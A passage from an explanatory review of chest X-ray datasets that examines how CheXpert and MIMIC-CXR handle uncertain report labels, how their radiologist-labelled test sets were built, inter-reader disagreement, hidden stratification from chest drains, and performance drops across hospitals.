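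Oakden-Rayner checked ChestX-ray14 using two rules that gave very different results for atelectasis, and either result is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. A CheXpert model's results are similarly hard to interpret if its developers don't say how they handled the uncertain labels.

U-Ones raises the share of CheXpert's training images labeled positive for pneumonia from 2.7% to 11.1%, and 76% of those positives come from hedged reports. This could explain much of the poor result for pneumonia in Rafferty and Rajan's audit, if they counted uncertain labels as positive. U-Zeros makes the opposite error by labeling an X-ray negative for pneumonia even when its report says "cannot exclude pneumonia."

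Later researchers have nevertheless kept using U-Zeros. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* groups uncertain mentions in CheXpert with negative ones, "following established practice", and *RoentMod*, a study of misleading shortcuts in image-reading models, does the same with MIMIC-CXR. The first study also took its 29,318 CheXpert test images from the data labelled this way. In such a test, a high score for an image reported as "possible pneumonia" counts against the model even if the patient has pneumonia.

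### Grading the doubt

*Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) argues that turning every uncertain label into a 0 or a 1 is certain to produce many wrong labels, and instead replaces each one with a random number close to 1 or close to 0. This makes the model less confident about those images. But the training penalty depends on the average of the random numbers, so the method still treats "probable" and "cannot exclude" alike.

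*Expert Uncertainty and Severity Aware Chest X-Ray Classification by Multi-Relationship Graph Learning* (2023) gives each mention of a finding in a MIMIC-CXR report a probability based on how experts rate its wording. Definite findings receive 1.0, and hedged ones receive 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Of the 4,238 hedged mentions of atelectasis, 83% received 0.7, while 53% of the 701 hedged mentions of consolidation received 0.3. Hedged wording therefore tends to suggest that atelectasis is present and, by a small margin, that consolidation is absent, which agrees with what Irvin and colleagues saw at Stanford. The probabilities still describe the language of the reports and would need checking against images.

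That study had only 94 hedged mentions of cardiomegaly, compared with 6,846 definite ones, while CheXpert has about three uncertain cardiomegaly images for every ten positive ones. The hospitals and the selection of images differ, but part of the gap is probably because the study's method rates phrases that express doubt, and "heart size is stable" contains no such phrase.

Two papers from 2025 make finer distinctions. *Rep-GLS* scores doubt on seven levels. Confident wording gives a stronger training signal than an ordinary yes or no, and the most doubtful wording gives one close to an even split. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* argues that fixed rules can't measure doubt well because the same hedge means different things in different contexts. It also treats unstated reasoning as a separate kind of uncertainty. When a report gives only a diagnosis, the method adds the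 findings that typically lead to it, using expert-defined pathways for 14 common diagnoses. This could fill in some blank labels, but the added findings are assumptions and may not be visible on the patient's X-ray.

More accurate label extraction may not produce a better model. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, mark findings in reports on arm and shoulder X-rays as true, false or uncertain. It was correct on 98.6% of 61,488 labels. The researchers then trained one set of models counting uncertain labels as true and another counting them as false, and found no effect on performance. For elbows, the average AUC was 0.80 either way. However, an average over many findings can obscure a change in one of them, and the result may not apply to chest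 X-rays, where uncertain labels for pneumonia outnumber positive ones three to one.

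## How the test sets were built and what they can show

However a developer treats uncertain labels in training, a test of the finished model is only as good as its reference standard. CheXpert's comes from radiologists who looked at the images, while MIMIC-CXR's has always come from the written reports.

| Set | Who decided the answers | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert validation (200 studies, 234 images) | majority of three radiologists | images |
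| CheXpert test (500 studies, 668 images) | majority of five radiologists | images |
| MIMIC-CXR test, original release | two labelling programs | reports |
| MIMIC-CXR test, 2024 addition | one radiologist | reports |

### How a model can pass by repeating errors

A software-labelled test can be very misleading, as ChestX-ray14's "emphysema" label shows. If the 50 images with that label in Oakden-Rayner's sample were the positive cases in a test, a model that recognized the lung disease perfectly would find only seven of them, a sensitivity of 14%. A model that recognized only air under the skin would have a sensitivity of 86%, so a developer relying on this result would choose the wrong model for detecting the lung disease.

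Testing on another hospital's images doesn't necessarily expose the problem. Oakden-Rayner points out in the 2021 thesis that outside datasets often share the training data's labelling method, so a model can score unreasonably well on them too. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR share a labelling method in this way. If radiologists at both hospitals tend to leave long-standing enlarged hearts out of their reports, a model trained on Stanford's images that fails to flag those hearts will also look accurate on the Boston images.

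Irvin and colleagues at Stanford call ChestX-ray14 a problematic benchmark because software extracted its test labels from radiology reports. They present CheXpert's evaluation sets, which radiologists labeled by reading the images, as the remedy.

### CheXpert's panels of radiologists

For the validation set, the team drew 200 patients at random and took one study from each. Three radiologists separately marked each observation as present, probably present, probably absent or absent. The team counted the first two answers as positive and the other two as negative, then took the majority. It drew the 500 test studies from the 1,000 whose reports it had used to test the labeler. Eight radiologists read these in the same way. Five supplied the reference standard, and the team compared the model with the other three. The training, validation and test sets have no patients in common.

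Reducing four answers to two discards how certain the readers were. If three of five readers think edema is probably present and two are sure it is absent, the study counts as positive. With "present" and "absent" swapped, it counts as negative. A model gets the same penalty for misclassifying either study as for misclassifying one on which all five readers were certain.

Oakden-Rayner had already criticized a similar test set for MURA, an earlier Stanford dataset. Three radiologists read 207 studies, but the team didn't use their answers to measure the quality of the original labels. It also didn't report results for subgroups or state the labelling rules. For CheXpert, the team did score the report-derived labels against the panel's, but again reported no subgroup results. It took label names from a standard glossary where it could, but didn't publish the panel's rules for borderline cases,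 such as how wide a heart must be to count as enlarged.

Stanford at first kept the test set private, so developers could not train on the answers, and scored other teams' models itself. Garbin and colleagues count 167 submissions by March 2021. A team that submitted many versions could still learn which changes raised its score. Outside researchers have since obtained the test data. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), Elangovan, Xu and colleagues used the 500 X-rays and the answers of all eight readers to test recent general-purpose models. As more people gain access, it becomes harder to be sure that a new model was not trained on the images.

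### The model against three radiologists

Irvin and colleagues compared their model with the three remaining radiologists on five findings. The model beat each radiologist on cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion, but did not beat their majority vote on any of these. It beat two of the three on consolidation, and all three did better than the model on atelectasis. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 for atelectasis to 0.97 for pleural effusion.

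A radiologist's yes-or-no answers give one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate, which make a single point on a graph. The model gives each X-ray a score, so each cut-off produces a different point, and the points form a curve. The team counted the model as better when the radiologist's point lay below the curve. In that case some cut-off would have beaten the radiologist, but a hospital has to choose its cut-off before it knows the correct answers.

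The team acknowledges that it did not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant. It also notes that neither the model nor the radiologists had the patient's history or earlier X-rays, and that radiologists do worse without them. The study therefore compared the model with radiologists who lacked information they normally have.

The choice of readers may also have favoured the model. The three radiologists who labelled the validation set also sat on the five-person test panel, so whenever they agreed, they decided the answer. The team had used these three radiologists' validation labels to choose which versions of the model to keep. If the three tended to call borderline hearts enlarged, the selection would have favoured versions that did the same, whereas the three radiologists competing with the model were not selected this way. The effect is probably small, because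 the model learned mainly from reports.

The model's results for consolidation show why a high AUC can be misleading. Its AUC was at least 0.9, but its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly its average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.44. So on average, the panel found no consolidation in more than half of the images the model flagged. This can happen when a finding is uncommon, because even a low false-alarm rate among the many negative images produces more false alarms than there are true cases.

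### What MIMIC-CXR offers instead

The MIT team's original release included a file that assigned every image to a training, validation or test set, so that researchers could compare their models on the same cases. Software had extracted the labels in all three sets from radiology reports, so a high score on the test set showed that a model could predict the software's output for new patients.

Version 2.1.0, which Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (2024) describe in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, added a single radiologist's labels for test-set reports. The MIT team had originally used these labels to evaluate the two labelling programs. The labels correct the software's misreadings, and the radiologist was more careful with reports that left the answer open. For example, the radiologist marked "No Finding" as uncertain when a report said only "no change from previous". But findings omitted from the reports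 are still missing from the test labels. Because there was no second reader, the file also doesn't show which labels are debatable.

### Too few cases of rare findings

CheXpert's validation set has the better kind of label but very few examples of some findings. According to Garbin and colleagues, it contains eight images with pneumothorax, eight with pneumonia, one with a lung lesion and none with a fracture. Missing one pneumothorax lowers a model's measured sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. Even a model that finds all eight could have a true sensitivity of only 63%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. For lung lesions, the measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. Sensitivity for fractures can't be measured, although the training set has 9,040 images labelled with a fracture.

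The team focused on five findings partly because they were common enough in the validation set. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 points either way takes roughly 60 positive images. If 3.4% of images show a pneumothorax, as in the validation set, a test set would need about 1,800 images to include that many, but the full test set has 668.

The absence of fractures is also hard to explain by chance. Stanford's labeler found a fracture in 3.9% of the training studies, so a random sample of 200 should contain about eight. If the panel had recognized fractures as often as the reports mentioned them, it would have had about a 1 in 2,700 chance of finding none. The original radiologists may have spotted fractures with help from the patient's history or earlier images. A majority vote also discards a subtle fracture that only one of three readers notices.

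By contrast, the panel found an enlarged cardiomediastinum on 46.6% of validation images, while only 4.8% of training images have a positive label for it. Part of this gap may come from the panel's labelling scheme, which automatically added a broader finding when certain specific ones were marked. A model trained on the reports and tested on the panel's labels is still scored against a different definition from the one it learned. If it does badly on this finding, the developer can't tell whether it failed to detect the abnormality or learned a narrower meaning of the label.

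### When the readers disagree

A reference standard based on votes also depends on who votes. In *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, Abdalla and Fine (2023) recalculated CheXpert's test answers using different panels of five of the eight readers, from 56 possible panels. A catalogue entry for the data (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019, *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)*) summarizes the result as over 90% agreement for pneumothorax and support devices and low agreement for pneumonia and consolidation.

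The 90% agreement is strong evidence that readers labelled support devices consistently, but weak evidence that they did so for pneumothorax. Two readers who each marked a random 46% of images as showing a device would agree on only about half of the images. Two who each marked a random 3.4% as showing a pneumothorax would agree on 93%, almost always because both had marked it absent. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa correct for this chance agreement. They equal 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

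*CheXthought* (2026) reports kappa for a much larger group of 22,712 images, each with between two and 36 readings, using CheXpert's 14 labels.

| Finding | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Support devices | 0.78 |
| Edema | 0.71 |
| Fracture | 0.70 |
| Atelectasis | 0.69 |
| Consolidation | 0.61 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.36 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 |
| Pleural Other | 0.23 |

Agreement between readers on pneumonia is poor in both studies. Agreement on consolidation is reasonably good here, unlike in CheXpert's test set, so the disagreement there may have come partly from that set's particular readers or images. "Pleural Other" is a catch-all for thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring, and readers tend to name the specific abnormality instead of choosing the broad label.

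Disagreement among panel members limits the score that even an expert can reach. Elangovan and colleagues reason that if three of five radiologists choose an answer, another radiologist with similar training has about a 60% chance of choosing it too. The three extra CheXpert readers came close to this prediction, with an average accuracy of 0.63 where the panel had split three to two and 0.95 where it was unanimous.

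For F1, the ceiling also depends on how common the finding is. If a reader matches the majority with probability *p*, and a share *m* of images is positive, the expected score is

F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.9, the formula gives 0.90 when half the images are positive, 0.64 when a tenth are, and 0.38 at pneumonia's 3.4% in the validation set. It probably underestimates experts on rare findings, because it uses the same rate of agreement for positive and negative images, but most X-rays without pneumonia are easy to recognize as negative.

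Disagreement within the panel complicates claims that a model has matched radiologists. On support devices, the three readers had an F1 score of 0.98 where the panel was unanimous, over 22 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3. Where the panel had split three to two, the readers fell to 0.72, while the four models in the study stayed at around 0.76. A single score over all images combines clear cases, where radiologists were much better, with disputed ones, where random guessing would do nearly as well. Irvin and colleagues did not separate the two in their comparison, so their model could have outperformed radiologists partly on images about which radiologists disagree.

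### Chest drains and hidden stratification

An overall score can also hide poor performance on an important subgroup of patients, a problem Oakden-Rayner calls hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and three co-authors demonstrated this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), using pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in ChestX-ray14. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and it appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax-labelled images in Oakden-Rayner's earlier sample, so a model can score well by detecting the drain.

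The co-authors scored a model separately on pneumothorax images with and without a drain. Its AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. The images without a drain matter more to a hospital because those patients may need urgent treatment, while patients with a drain have already been diagnosed.

The overall AUC depends on the mix of patients. If both groups are compared with the same negative images, the overall AUC is the average of their AUCs, weighted by the number of positive images in each group. The same model would score 0.92 on a test set where 90% of the positive images had a drain and 0.86 on one where half did.

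Wrong labels could account for some or all of the gap. In Oakden-Rayner's sample, only 60% of the pneumothorax labels were right on images without a drain, although that figure rests on about ten images. If 40% of the experiment's positives without drains were also mislabelled, and the model ranked those images no higher than ordinary negatives, its AUC on the real cases without drains would be (0.77 − 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.6, or 0.95. Separating the two explanations would require a test set that radiologists had checked for both collapsed lungs and drains.

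CheXpert's panel of radiologists could have provided labels that partly test whether a model detects pneumothorax or only the chest drains used to treat it. A radiologist who sees a drain but no trapped air should mark pneumothorax as absent, so a model that only looked for drains would produce false alarms. But the validation set has only eight pneumothorax images, too few to divide into groups, and its labels do not identify drains, because "support devices" also covers pacemakers and other tubes. In the training set, 60% of the images positive for pneumothorax are also positive for support devices, compared with 52% of all images. The two often occur together, but the labels don't show how many of the devices are drains. MIMIC-CXR users can build a test subgroup by searching the reports for mentions of a chest tube, though the pneumothorax labels would still come from the report text.

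### What one hospital's test set leaves out

Because each dataset comes from a single institution, its test set has the same mix of X-ray machines, patients and reporting habits as its training set. Garbin and colleagues warn that models can do worse on images from other institutions and machines.

Rafferty and Rajan, whose 2025 study also included the radiologist audit, tested this by training several types of model on one public dataset and scoring them on others. The models performed substantially worse on the other datasets, with pronounced drops in F1 and in the area under the precision-recall curve. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a model to recognize which dataset an image came from, and it was almost always right. The images therefore contain visible traces of their source, and a disease model can learn to rely on these traces if the disease is more common in one source.

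Some of the fall in F1 may come from differences in how common a finding is at each hospital. A model with a sensitivity of 80% that correctly clears 90% of the images without a finding has an F1 score of 0.79 if 30% of a hospital's images show the finding. At a hospital where only 5% do, its score drops to 0.43, although it is just as good at telling images with the finding from those without it. Differences in labelling rules between datasets can also lower the score. A developer moving a model from Stanford to another hospital would need to measure sensitivity and false alarms there, on images that local radiologists have read, before choosing a cut-off.
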